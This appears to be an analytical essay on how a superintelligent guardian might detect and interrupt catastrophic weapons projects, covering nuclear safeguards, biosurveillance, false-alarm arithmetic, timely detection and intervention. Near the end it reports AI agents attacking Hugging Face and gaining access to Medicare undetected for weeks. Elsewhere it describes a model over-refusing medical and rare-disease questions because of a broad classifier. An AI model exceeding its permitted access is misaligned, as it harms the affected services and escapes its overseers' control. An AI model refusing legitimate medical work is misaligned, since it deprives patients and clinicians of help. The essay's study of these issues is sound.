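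Syria had not accepted the protocol when it built a reactor near the Euphrates, probably starting around 2001. It never declared the building to the IAEA. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been a reactor. The reactor had not started operating, so it gave off none of the fission heat or radioactive gases that would have made it fairly conspicuous. From above, it looked like a large, plain building in the desert. Some of the best evidence that American officials published in 2008 came from photographs taken inside it.

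The guardian wants to find a reactor before it has produced any plutonium, so it can't wait for the reactor to give off heat. It has to notice the construction work, the purchases of unusual materials or the people involved, all of which are much weaker evidence than a river that is suddenly a few degrees warmer.

### Why biology is harder

A biology laboratory in full operation gives off almost no distinctive signal that can be detected from outside. Its freezers, incubators and ventilation use electricity, but so does the equipment in a hospital or a restaurant kitchen. It makes little noise. The most dangerous laboratories filter their air to keep microbes in, and any that escaped would be hard to pick out from the harmless microbes that fill the air and soil outside.

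Biology also has no equivalent of the significant quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Unlike plutonium, microbes reproduce, so the amount that matters at the start may be too small to weigh, and no accountant could detect its loss by checking the stock. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate and no declaration thresholds comparable to those for chemicals. Health authorities can find a new disease by testing patients or sewage, but only after somebody has released it.

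That leaves records and direct observation. Records include DNA orders, equipment purchases, staff lists and the data stored on laboratory computers, and a superintelligence could compare them quickly. Direct observation requires an inspector or a camera in each room. If the roughly 156,000 ordinary biology laboratories had four rooms each, they would need about 620,000 cameras. That is affordable, but the cameras would miss anyone working elsewhere.

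Cameras also have detection thresholds, measured in seconds rather than kilograms. The cheapest version of the freedom tag considered earlier analyses one frame every ten seconds, so an action that takes three seconds has a 30 per cent chance of appearing in a frame. If a project involved ten such actions and nothing else looked suspicious, the tag would miss all of them about 3 per cent of the time, even if its software recognised everything in those frames. The project would have to involve at least 45 such actions for the chance of missing them all to fall below one in 8.2 million. With one frame analysed per second, the same software would catch every one.

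## Telling a dangerous project from ordinary work

Even with complete footage of a dangerous project, the guardian could not stop it without recognising that it was dangerous. A person mixing liquids in a kitchen might be cooking, cleaning or making a weapon. In the reference case, the guardian would have to pick out 820 real attempts a year from everything else that 8.2 billion people do.

Three numbers describe how well a detector does this. Its sensitivity is the share of real attempts that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is how often it flags harmless activity. The share of its alarms that are real depends on both of these, and on how rare attempts are:

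share of alarms that are real = (s × A) / (s × A + f × N)

Here s is the sensitivity, A is the number of attempts per year, f is the false-alarm rate and N is the number of harmless person-days per year. A person-day is one person observed for one day.

### Why almost all alarms would be false

With 8.2 billion people, N is about 3 trillion. Suppose the detector catches every attempt and raises one false alarm per million person-days. It would wrongly flag the average person only once in 2,700 years, but it would still produce 8,200 false alarms a day worldwide, or about 3 million a year, so only about one alarm in 3,650 would be real. To achieve this false-alarm rate, software in a freedom tag that checks a frame every ten seconds could make only one mistake in 8.6 billion frames.

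Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the reference case, that would be 82,000 innocent people a year. If every alarm led to an arrest, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 2.7 per 100 million person-days to stay within that limit. He also mentions a milder policy of only barring people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials they would need. Many more false alarms would be tolerable if they led only to such a ban.

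Raising the threshold for an alarm produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. A polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight spies would also flag 1,598 loyal employees. A stricter threshold would flag only 39 loyal employees but miss eight spies.

The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest person 90 per cent of the time. This is generous, because the National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory studies. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, an index of 0.90 puts their averages about 1.8 standard deviations apart. The averages would have to be 9.9 standard deviations apart for a detector to miss only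 one attempt in 8.2 million and raise one false alarm per million person-days. A polygraph set to miss only one liar in 8.2 million would wrongly flag 99.96 per cent of honest people.

### Searching for terrorists in databases

After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies hoped to find terrorists by searching records of phone calls, travel and purchases for suspicious patterns. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that identifying terrorists automatically in this way was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable". It also found little evidence that anyone had properly evaluated the programmes then in use.

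Software that learns from past cases works well against credit card fraud, which is common enough to provide plenty of examples. Terrorist attacks are too rare for that, and past attacks may not resemble the next one. Without examples, software can only look for unusual behaviour, and the National Research Council points out that ordinary people do unusual things all the time. They visit new places, withdraw more money than usual and phone people for the first time.

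Adding more data can make this worse. If a system tracks 200 independent features of each person's day, and each feature is unusual one day in a hundred, then 87 per cent of days will include at least one unusual feature.

The committee was much more positive about searches that start from a known suspect. In these searches, software speeds up ordinary detective work, such as listing the suspect's contacts, addresses and bank transfers. The committee also expected good results from baggage screening, because passengers often pack forbidden items by mistake and inspectors can open a bag to see whether the machine was right.

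The review is old, and a superintelligence would not need thousands of past attacks to understand how a weapon works. It could work out what a project requires and look for that. But attempts would still be rare, and most people who took what looked like a step in one would have an innocent reason.

### How often misuse classifiers are wrong

AI companies already use detectors to look for dangerous intentions among millions of harmless requests. These detectors, called misuse classifiers, are small AI systems that check both users' requests to a larger model and the model's answers, and block anything that looks dangerous.

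*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested classifiers designed to stop chemical-weapons questions. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, nearly all of them presumably harmless. If everyone on Earth had one conversation a day, the same rate would produce 31 million false alarms a day, about 3,800 times as many as in the reference case.

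False alarms became more common when Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. The company judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, so it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at first, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A less capable model was supposed to answer them instead. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the less capable model took over in under 5 per cent of all sessions, including those where the block was correct.

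The rate was much higher for people with medical questions. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found that the model refused 17 per cent of questions from a medical licensing exam and 99.4 per cent of 1,122 rare-disease cases. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused almost none of either. The refusals had little to do with danger. Fable 5 refused nearly every case in a collection that was mostly severe metabolic disorders in children. It refused only about half the cases in another collection, and most of those it answered were autoimmune diseases in adults. Of three cases of Marfan syndrome, it answered two and refused one. The study does not prove that the biology classifier caused the refusals, but the pattern fits Anthropic's account of how broad the classifier was.

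Computer security has also had trouble telling dangerous work from ordinary work. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes an IBM researcher who complained that Fable 5 rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a newer classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. So a large share of the false alarms came from crude rules that better engineering could fix. But Anthropic did not say how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses, and the classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, where harmless and dangerous work are hardest to tell apart.

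A low false-alarm rate doesn't show that a screening system can detect danger. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models screened biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 never called a harmless sequence dangerous, but it also let every toxin through. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to examine 76 per cent of the toxins and 7 per cent of the harmless sequences. Its refusals were clearly related to danger, but they don't show that it had identified which sequences were toxins.

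### Checking alarms in stages

The guardian could investigate the people its sensors flag and arrest only some of them. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon starts with an automatic flag, followed by a closer look, a question to the person wearing the sensors, a visit and finally an arrest. Each step takes more resources and intrudes more than the last, so the early steps should clear as many innocent people as possible.

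In the following example, the tags wrongly flag each person once in a thousand days. A larger model then reviews an hour of footage at one frame per second, which costs $3.60 at a dollar per million tokens. That price, the other prices, and all the clearance rates are assumptions.

| Stage | Innocent people reaching it per day | Cost per person | Cost per year | Share cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
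| Closer look | 8.2 million | $3.60 | $11 billion | 99% |
| Question through the tag | 82,000 | $1 | $30 million | 90% |
| Inspection | 8,200 | $500 | $1.5 billion | 97% |
| Detention for a week | 246 | $1,400 | $126 million | |

The whole process costs about $12 billion a year, or $1.50 per person, a small fraction of what the tags themselves cost. It detains about 110 innocent people for each real plotter, close to Bostrom's ratio. But the cost depends heavily on how often the tags flag people in the first stage. If they flagged everybody once a day, the closer looks alone would cost almost $11 trillion a year, about 9 per cent of the world economy.

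Over an 80-year life, an average person would have about a one in four chance of being questioned, a 3 per cent chance of an inspection and a one in 1,100 chance of detention. The burden would be much heavier for chemists, farmers and anyone else whose normal work looks suspicious. False alarms can also do harm beyond their financial cost. The National Research Council warns that agencies relying on polygraphs may have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees to improve their chance of catching one spy.

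Each stage can also clear a guilty person, which is the larger problem. If the flag, the closer look, the question, the inspection and the detention each wrongly cleared 1 per cent of real cases, the system would miss 4.9 per cent of attempts, or 40 a year. Without other safeguards, the system would meet the tolerable miss rate only if each stage wrongly cleared no more than one real case in 41 million.

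One remedy is to let only a visiting inspector clear an alarm, so that a good excuse on the phone is never enough. Inspecting every alarm in person would cost about $1.5 trillion a year. A cheaper option is to record every cleared alarm and treat a second alarm about the same person more seriously, but this works only if the project triggers a second alarm before it is too late.

A commercial system described in *SIRF* (2026) divides the work differently. A simple program flags suspicious users of an online service, and an AI model checks them again. The model automatically escalates about 10 per cent of the flagged cases and releases those it is most confident are harmless. It never decides uncertain cases automatically, and those users stay under the restrictions already in place. The guardian could not leave a possible weapon half-built in someone's home while it remained unsure.

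### What Japanese police knew about Aum Shinrikyo

Japanese police had years of warnings about Aum Shinrikyo before its attack on the Tokyo subway. In November 1989 Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented families trying to get relatives out of the cult, disappeared from his home with his wife and baby son. Sakamoto's relatives found an Aum badge in the flat. Cult members had murdered all three, but the police made no arrests for the killings until 1995.

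On 27 June 1994 the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, an innocent local man who had reported the emergency and whose wife was in a coma from the gas. He had chemicals at home, and newspapers treated him as the likely culprit for months.

In July 1994 people living near an Aum compound in another prefecture complained about foul fumes. Police later found traces of chemicals linked to sarin in the soil nearby, and the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a national newspaper, reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. After Aum members kidnapped a man in Tokyo at the end of February, the police planned raids on the cult for 22 March. Aum attacked the subway on 20 March, partly to disrupt the raids it expected.

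The police therefore made both kinds of mistake. They suspected an innocent man because he owned chemicals, and they were slow to act against a group connected with a disappearance, toxic fumes and traces of a nerve agent. Combining this evidence would have helped more than better sensors, because different prefectural forces handled different parts of it. Aum's legal status as a religious organisation also made the police more cautious about investigating it.

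A superintelligence with access to all the police files would probably have suspected Aum by the autumn of 1994. But the case was unusually easy in hindsight. Aum had thousands of followers, large buildings and a history of violence, while one person working alone might have committed no earlier crime for the police to investigate.

### What a superintelligence would add

Combining evidence from different sources can make up for very low initial odds. In the reference case, the odds that a particular person is starting an attempt on a particular day are about one in 3.65 billion. A clue that is a hundred times as common among plotters as among innocent people multiplies those odds by a hundred. Four such independent clues would raise them to about one in 36, which is better than the ratio Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept. A fifth would make the person more likely to be guilty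 than innocent.

But clues often occur together for innocent reasons. A vaccine researcher may buy specialised equipment, read about dangerous diseases, handle microbes and work alone at night. All four clues follow from the job, so together they may be little more evidence of a dangerous project than the first one alone. A system that treated them as independent evidence would wrongly accuse many vaccine researchers.

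To help clear these people, the guardian could check whether the researcher has an employer, an approved project and colleagues who know about the work. Anthropic already does something similar on a small scale. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is working "a range of account trust signals" into its checks so that they block fewer legitimate requests. But a trusted person who turns dangerous would face less scrutiny.

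A superintelligence could also question millions of people at once, in their own languages and with expert knowledge of their work. This could be much more useful than a polygraph, which measures bodily reactions such as heart rate. According to the National Research Council, honest people can show the same reactions as liars because they are anxious about the test or belong to a stigmatised group. The superintelligence could ask what is in a jar, ask to see it more closely and compare the answer with purchase records. If doubts remained, an inspector could test the contents. The polygraph has no comparable follow-up test, which is one reason the council advised against using it to screen employees.

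### When the acts are the same

Some harmless projects begin with the same steps as harmful ones, so even a perfect description of what a person is doing might not show whether the project is dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, studied toxic components of snake venom.

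Two scientists might do exactly the same work on Monday with the same honest purpose, and one of them might decide on Friday to misuse the result. On Monday there is no hostile plan for the guardian to discover, however intelligent it is and however many sensors it has. If it flags people based on the work alone, the share it flags correctly can't be higher than the share who will later misuse the result. If a million scientists do the work and one will misuse it, the guardian will flag all of them and be wrong about 999,999.

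The guardian could try to predict each scientist's decision from their history, personality and circumstances. It might do this much better than any psychologist, and the predictions could help it decide whom to watch. But they would be about people who had not yet chosen to do anything wrong, and some who seemed very likely to do so would decide against it.

The guardian could also restrict the steps that dangerous and harmless projects share, whatever people's intentions. It could ban those steps, which would prevent some vaccines and medicines from being made, or allow them only in monitored laboratories with a second person present. In the reference case, where household materials are enough, the shared steps might be part of ordinary cooking or cleaning, and neither rule would be practical. The guardian would then have to wait until the dangerous project began to look different from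 the harmless one. Waiting would prevent many false accusations but leave less time to stop the dangerous project.

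## The time between detection and irreversible harm

If the guardian waits until a dangerous project looks different from a harmless one, it may recognise the project too late to stop it. The point of no return is the moment after which stopping the attempt no longer prevents the catastrophe. The intervention window is the time between detection and that moment. The guardian has to check the alarm, reach the site and end the attempt within that window.

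The time between detection and irreversible harm depends on how long the project takes as well as how good the sensors are. A weapon that takes two months to build leaves at most two months to intervene, less however long the work goes unnoticed. Even perfect sensors leave no more than an afternoon if the weapon can be built in one.

### The rule of timely detection

Engineers who protect nuclear sites against thieves and saboteurs have studied this problem for decades. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a method, simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator, for estimating the chance that guards will interrupt an intruder in time. In such methods, detection helps only if the remaining obstacles will delay the attacker for longer than the guards need to respond. If a thief can empty a vault and leave in one minute, and the guards need two, an alarm on the vault door won't stop the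 theft.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from a training course, calls this the principle of timely detection. The response time includes passing on the alarm, assessing it, alerting the guards and deploying them. The last sensor on the attacker's path that still leaves them enough time is the critical detection point. If the sensors up to and including that point work independently and detect the attacker with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the chance of an interruption is

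1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

Sensors beyond the critical detection point don't appear in the formula, because nobody can act on their alarms in time.

Training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory describe how to find the critical detection point by counting backwards from the end of the crime. In their example, the guards need 100 seconds to respond. The intruder's last two steps are crossing an open area, which takes 30 seconds, and climbing out over a fence, which takes 10. An alarm at the start of the crossing would leave the guards 40 seconds, so the analyst keeps adding earlier steps until the total exceeds 100 seconds.

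Guards who arrive in time may still fail to stop the attacker, so Sandia multiplies the chance that they arrive in time by the chance that they then succeed. The calculations here cover only the chance that they arrive in time.

### A project with four steps

The same rule applies to a project that takes weeks. Suppose somebody has to acquire materials, then build, test and transport a weapon before releasing it. The guardian has one chance to detect each step, at its start.

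| Step | Duration | Chance of detection | Time left before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 30 days | 50% | 58 days |
| Building | 20 days | 60% | 28 days |
| Testing | 7 days | 70% | 8 days |
| Transport | 1 day | 30% | 1 day |

If the guardian needs two days to respond, detecting the transport step does not help, because the release will happen first. The other three chances to detect an attempt all fail in 6 per cent of cases (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3), so the guardian interrupts 94 per cent of attempts. If it can respond in two hours, detecting the transport step also helps, and the guardian interrupts 95.8 per cent.

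Both results fall far short of the reference case, in which the system faces 820 attempts a year and can miss only one in 8.2 million.

| Response time | Steps that count | Attempts interrupted | Attempts missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | All four | 95.8% | 34 |
| 2 days | First three | 94% | 49 |
| 10 days | First two | 80% | 164 |
| 30 days | Acquisition only | 50% | 410 |
| 60 days | None | 0% | 820 |

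A faster response still helps somewhat, because it lets the guardian use more of its sensors. If these were the only safeguards and all the steps were equally easy to detect, a guardian with a two-day response would have to detect each of the first three steps 99.5 per cent of the time. A two-hour response would let it use a fourth step as well, and detecting each step 98.1 per cent of the time would be enough.

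Slowing the attacker down can work just as well as speeding up the guards. If checkpoints stretched the journey from one day to three, a two-day response would also interrupt 95.8 per cent of attempts. But the delay helps only if it comes after detection. An extra month before the guardian's first chance to notice anything would not change the result.

In this example, however, better early detection helps more than either. Raising the chance of detecting the acquisition step from 50 to 90 per cent would let the guardian interrupt 98.8 per cent of attempts, even with the two-day response. Early detection also gives the guardian more time to investigate, so it might clear an innocent suspect without disturbing them. It can watch for 26 days before sending anyone if it notices the project when building starts, but for only six if it first notices when testing starts. It must be careful with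 these estimates, because a suspect who had already built half the weapon in secret would finish sooner than expected.

#### Why the example is optimistic

The figures assume that detection always comes at the start of a step. If it came at a random time during the step instead, one in seven alarms during testing would come too late for the two-day response, because less than two days would remain before release. The share of attempts interrupted would then fall from 94 to 92 per cent.

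Alarm messages can also fail to reach the guards. *EASI Model*, a textbook appendix on Bennett's method, bases the chance of an alarm on both the sensor detecting the intruder and the message getting through. If 5 per cent of messages were lost, the figure of 94 per cent would fall to 92.4 per cent.

Response times vary too, so a response that is faster on average can still arrive too late. Suppose transport takes 24 hours on average with a standard deviation of 6 hours, and the response takes 20 hours on average with a standard deviation of 8. If both times follow normal distributions, the response will arrive too late 34 per cent of the time. For it to be late only once in 8.2 million attempts, it would have to be about 52 hours faster on average, which is more than twice the average transport time. In 2024 Tsvetkov proposed simulating the guards' and intruders' times separately for each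 way of attacking a nuclear site, to find out how often the guards would be late.

Finally, different projects can take different paths. Sandia National Laboratories rates a site by the path where its protection is weakest, since an attacker may choose that one. By this standard, a guardian that interrupts 94 per cent of attempts along one path and 80 per cent along another scores 80 per cent.

A superintelligence could assess an alarm and alert a patrol within seconds, which would leave travel as nearly all of the response time.

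### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

The IAEA bases its deadline for detecting missing nuclear material on the conversion time, which is how long somebody would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary says the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, and sets the following goals for detecting the sudden loss of a significant quantity.

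| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these, including scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

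The first row clearly breaks the rule of timely detection. If inspectors visited every 30 days and a thief took plutonium metal at a random time between visits, there would be a 33 per cent chance of the next visit falling within ten days of the theft and a 23 per cent chance of it falling within seven. If the response took two days, the chances of completing it within those periods would be 27 and 17 per cent, even if every visit revealed the theft.

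The window may be longer, because the conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the necessary workshops already exist, that the builders have practised with substitute materials, and that the rest of the bomb is ready. A state with a secret programme might meet these conditions, but a small group probably wouldn't. The conversion times also leave out the time it takes to transport the stolen material to the workshop and to assemble the weapon.

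The goals apply to states where the IAEA has not concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. In other states, it may accept longer delays. The conversion times are the same in the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary, but the agency now plans its inspections separately for each state and defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to notice a step toward a bomb.

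Faster inspection takes inspectors' time away from other work. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, describe disagreement over how quickly the agency needs to detect losses of nuclear material, and whether it should focus on detecting losses sooner or on detecting smaller ones. The two aims sometimes go together, since monthly accounts reveal a sudden loss both sooner and more reliably.

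Inspectors also need access to meet detection deadlines. The goal for Iran's highly enriched uranium was one month, but by June 2026 inspectors had been unable to check the damaged sites for a year.

### Harm that happens at once

How late a superintelligence can respond depends on how the harm unfolds. A bomb does most of its damage within seconds, so the superintelligence has to stop it before it detonates. Detecting the explosion comes too late to save the targeted city, but it can help find the culprits and prevent a second attack.

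A missile leaves a little more time. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and early-warning satellites can detect the heat of its engines soon after launch. The crew can't call it back, so launch is the point of no return unless the guardian already has interceptors in position that can destroy the missile or its warhead in flight. With interceptors, the guardian has half an hour at most, and less if a submarine fires the missile from closer to its target.

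Such short windows leave little time to check whether an alarm is real. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. A superintelligence could compare satellite, radar and other data much faster than Petrov. But the ground radars could not detect missiles below the horizon, so they would also have shown nothing for the first several minutes of a real attack.

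### Harm that grows

A disease gives the guardian a second chance, because its first victims are only a small share of the people it could eventually reach. The cost of delay then depends on how fast the disease spreads. If the number of infected people doubles every T days, it grows over a delay of d days by a factor of

2^(d/T)

If the number of people infected with a pathogen doubles every three days, a one-day delay means 26 per cent more infected people. A 14-day delay would turn an outbreak of 100 people into one of about 2,500, and a 30-day delay would turn it into one of about 100,000.

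A reasonable estimate of the point of no return is when more people are infected than the guardian can find and isolate, though the outbreak doesn't become unstoppable at any single moment. Suppose infections double every three days, and the guardian can handle 100,000 people at once and detects the outbreak at 100. It then has about 30 days. Doubling its capacity to 200,000 would gain three more days. Sensors that detected the outbreak at 10 people instead of 100 would gain about ten days, as much as a tenfold increase in capacity.

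Symptoms take time to appear, which shortens the window. If people fall ill five days after infection and the sensors detect only people who are ill, the true number of infected people is about 3.2 times the number detected. The guardian would then have 25 days instead of 30.

Besides reaching people who are already sick, a superintelligence would have to slow the spread of the disease. If cases double every three days and each infection leads to the next after about five days, each infected person infects about 3.2 others. The superintelligence would have to prevent more than two-thirds of these infections before the outbreak began to shrink. It could help a great deal by tracing contacts faster or designing a vaccine within days, but factories would still need time to make the vaccine and health workers to give it to people.

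These calculations are sensitive to the doubling time. The first known cases of SARS, a severe lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, and the Chinese government first reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization about 87 days later. If cases had doubled every three days over that period, they would have increased more than 500-million-fold. SARS actually infected about 8,100 people, and health authorities had contained it by July 2003. It was comparatively easy to contain because it spread much more slowly than the pathogen in the example and patients were most infectious when they were already visibly ill, so a slow response was still in time. A guardian could not count on these traits in a pathogen that somebody had designed to spread.

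### Machines that copy themselves

Nobody has built a machine that could consume plants and animals and turn them into copies of itself, but people have worried about such machines, called "grey goo", since the 1980s. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) is the most detailed study of how much warning they would give. Freitas considers it highly unlikely that anyone would create them by accident, because designing them would take a long, deliberate effort.

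Freitas estimates that the smallest workable machine would need about 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of a single machine could consume all life on Earth's surface in a little over two hours. But building each copy would release heat, and machines that worked that fast would heat the planet until the living matter they fed on burned. Machines slow enough to add only about 4°C to global warming would take some 20 months to do the same. Freitas thinks a rise of that size was close to what climate scientists in 2000 would have noticed immediately. Faster machines would give off more heat and so would be easier to detect. He recommends that satellites watch Earth's whole surface continuously in infrared to find unusual hot spots.

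The estimate of 20 months depends heavily on how efficient the machines are. Freitas assumes that each kilogram of new machinery takes about 100 megajoules to build. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler has argued that in theory 0.1 megajoules might be enough, although no known design comes close. With machines that efficient, the final doubling could take about 14 hours instead of 19 months, without making the planet any hotter than the slower doubling would.

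#### The grey dust scenario

One of Freitas's other scenarios leaves much less time. In it, tiny solar-powered machines float in the air and build copies of themselves, mostly from carbon dioxide, until they block out the sun. Starting from one machine, they would block 1 per cent of the light after 1.85 days and all of it after two days. Instruments available in 2000 could detect a change of about 1 per cent in sunlight, which would give defenders roughly 3.5 hours.

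The defence Freitas proposes is too slow to meet that deadline. About a million sites around the world would each launch 88 kilograms of small robots carrying very fine nets, which would sink through the air and filter out the machines. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours. He suggests a different arrangement could cut this to 15 minutes, but it would need 10,000 times as much netting.

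More sensitive detectors would help less than one might expect. While the machines multiply exponentially, the time left before they block all the light is

2,750 seconds × ln(1/f)

where f is their present mass as a share of the mass needed to block it. Freitas thinks that improved dust monitors might find them at less than a hundred-millionth of that mass. That would be a million times more sensitive than measuring sunlight, but would extend the warning only from 3.5 hours to about 14. To get 24 hours' warning, the guardian would have to notice the machines when they weighed about 8 grams altogether, spread through the whole atmosphere.

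Freitas is nevertheless fairly optimistic, for two reasons. His two-day estimate ignores the time the wind needs to spread the machines, which he puts at about 30 days from a single starting point. And once the machines have blocked the sunlight they run on, they can no longer multiply exponentially. He calculates they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air, so the nets could catch up. On this view, the harm would still be reversible after total darkness, provided that crops and ecosystems can survive a few days of it.

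This optimism depends on a defence already being in place when the threat is detected. Freitas argues that defenders have three advantages while the machines are still multiplying: they can build and position equipment in advance, they don't have to spend effort copying themselves, and breaking a complex machine is easier than making one. If the machines stop multiplying and begin to attack, only the first advantage remains fully effective. Freitas and Ralph Merkle's book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) repeats that effective defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. It also argues against banning nanotechnology research, on the grounds that a ban would fail and would mostly slow the responsible groups working on defences.

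### Information that nobody can recall

Some dangerous projects end with a publication. Once people have read the instructions for an easily made weapon, the guardian can't make them forget. Bostrom points out that anyone can now publish instantly and anonymously. In his easy-nukes story, the survivors of a ruined civilisation would pass the knowledge down the generations.

The last good opportunity to intervene is therefore before publication. A scientific paper takes months to write and review, which gives a guardian with access to drafts plenty of time. A post on a website might take a minute to write and a second to publish, so the guardian could stop it only if software checked each post before it appeared.

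Stopping one person in time can still fail if other people can work out the same thing. In March 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The order held until September, when a newspaper printed a letter from another writer containing similar information and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published its article in November.

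Removing a publication quickly still has some value. In the reference case, one person in a million is willing to destroy civilisation. If 1,000 randomly chosen people saw the instructions before the guardian deleted them, the chance that at least one was willing would be about 0.1 per cent. With 700,000 readers it would be about 50 per cent. The guardian could also watch the first thousand readers closely, which would be impossible with a billion. But people who look for such instructions are unlikely to be typical, and any of them could keep a copy or tell others. In the worst case, the first reader would be willing to use the instructions, and deletion would come too late.

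### Detection delays in two AI incidents

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI took a long time to learn what its own AI agents had done. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably its own. In August, it learned that its agents had also gained access to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June, at least 44 days earlier.

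Under the rule of timely detection, a delay of this kind has the same effect as a slower response. If the guardian in the four-step example learned of every step nine days late and then needed two days to respond, detecting the testing step would be as useless as detecting the transport step. The guardian would interrupt 80 per cent of attempts instead of 94 per cent. With a 44-day delay, only detecting the acquisition step would leave enough time to respond, and half of all attempts would succeed.

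## How an attempt would be stopped once found

Once the guardian recognises a real attempt, it can warn the person, cut off their supplies or money, switch off a machine they need, send an inspector or robot, arrest them, or attack the site with military weapons. The milder means are usually faster, because the guardian only has to send a signal, and they do less harm if the person turns out to be innocent. But they work only if the person obeys or depends on something the guardian controls.

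Comparing only the number of lives at stake would make the guardian use force far too readily. In the reference case, a successful attempt could kill all 8.2 billion people. If bombing a house kills 20, it saves lives on average when the alarm has more than a one in 410 million chance of being real. With one false alarm per million person-days, about one alarm in 3,650 is real, so the guardian would bomb every house it flagged and kill about 60 million people a year. A better rule is to use the mildest means that can stop the attempt within the intervention window and have a stronger one ready in case it fails.

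### Warnings and frozen accounts

A spoken warning can reach anyone with a working tag or phone within about a second. Bostrom expects that only a small fraction of people in his Panopticon would carry on after repeated warnings. This is plausible for people who didn't realise they were doing anything dangerous, so warnings might prevent many of the 820 accidents a year in the reference case. A mistaken warning delays an innocent person by a minute or two.

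Members of the apocalyptic residual have no reason to obey a warning, and they would learn from it that somebody has noticed them. In the four-step example, a plotter who has just begun testing a weapon is eight days from releasing it, but could release it in one day if a warning made them skip the test. The guardian should therefore have a responder close by before it speaks to anyone it seriously suspects.

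Cutting off supplies doesn't require the person's consent. Wherever people trade electronically, a bank can freeze an account and a supplier can cancel an order within seconds. But neither stops somebody who already has what they need. In the four-step example, the guardian notices the acquisition step only half the time, so this method could stop at most half of the attempts.

Mistakes also do more harm at this stage. A person with a frozen account may be unable to pay the rent, and cutting the electricity to a building could kill somebody on a home ventilator. In the earlier example of staged alarms, the guardian questions 82,000 innocent people a day. If it froze each one's account for a week, about 574,000 people would be locked out of their money at any given time.

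### Switching machines off

If a dangerous project needs a particular machine, the guardian may be able to disable that machine remotely. In 2022 Russian soldiers took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away. When the thieves tried to use the machines, they found somebody had locked them remotely.

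A lock that needs a signal to stop a machine will fail if the signal can't get through. Manufacturers could instead design machines that need regular permission to keep running, and could add this requirement to chips that already report their location. If each permission lasted a day, a machine would run for another 12 hours on average after the guardian refused to renew its permission. That would be soon enough to stop 16 H100s from reaching the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which would take them two years. It would be too late to stop 660,000 H100s, which would reach the limit in 25 minutes.

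Shorter permissions stop a dangerous project sooner but make honest users more dependent on the network. If hospital scanners needed permission every hour, a network failure of more than an hour would shut down every scanner in the region. For each kind of machine, the guardian would have to decide whether an unwanted shutdown or an unauthorised hour of use was worse.

Sabotage can disable machines that have no lock, but it is less reliable than a lock. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. The worm also infected many computers that had nothing to do with the plant.

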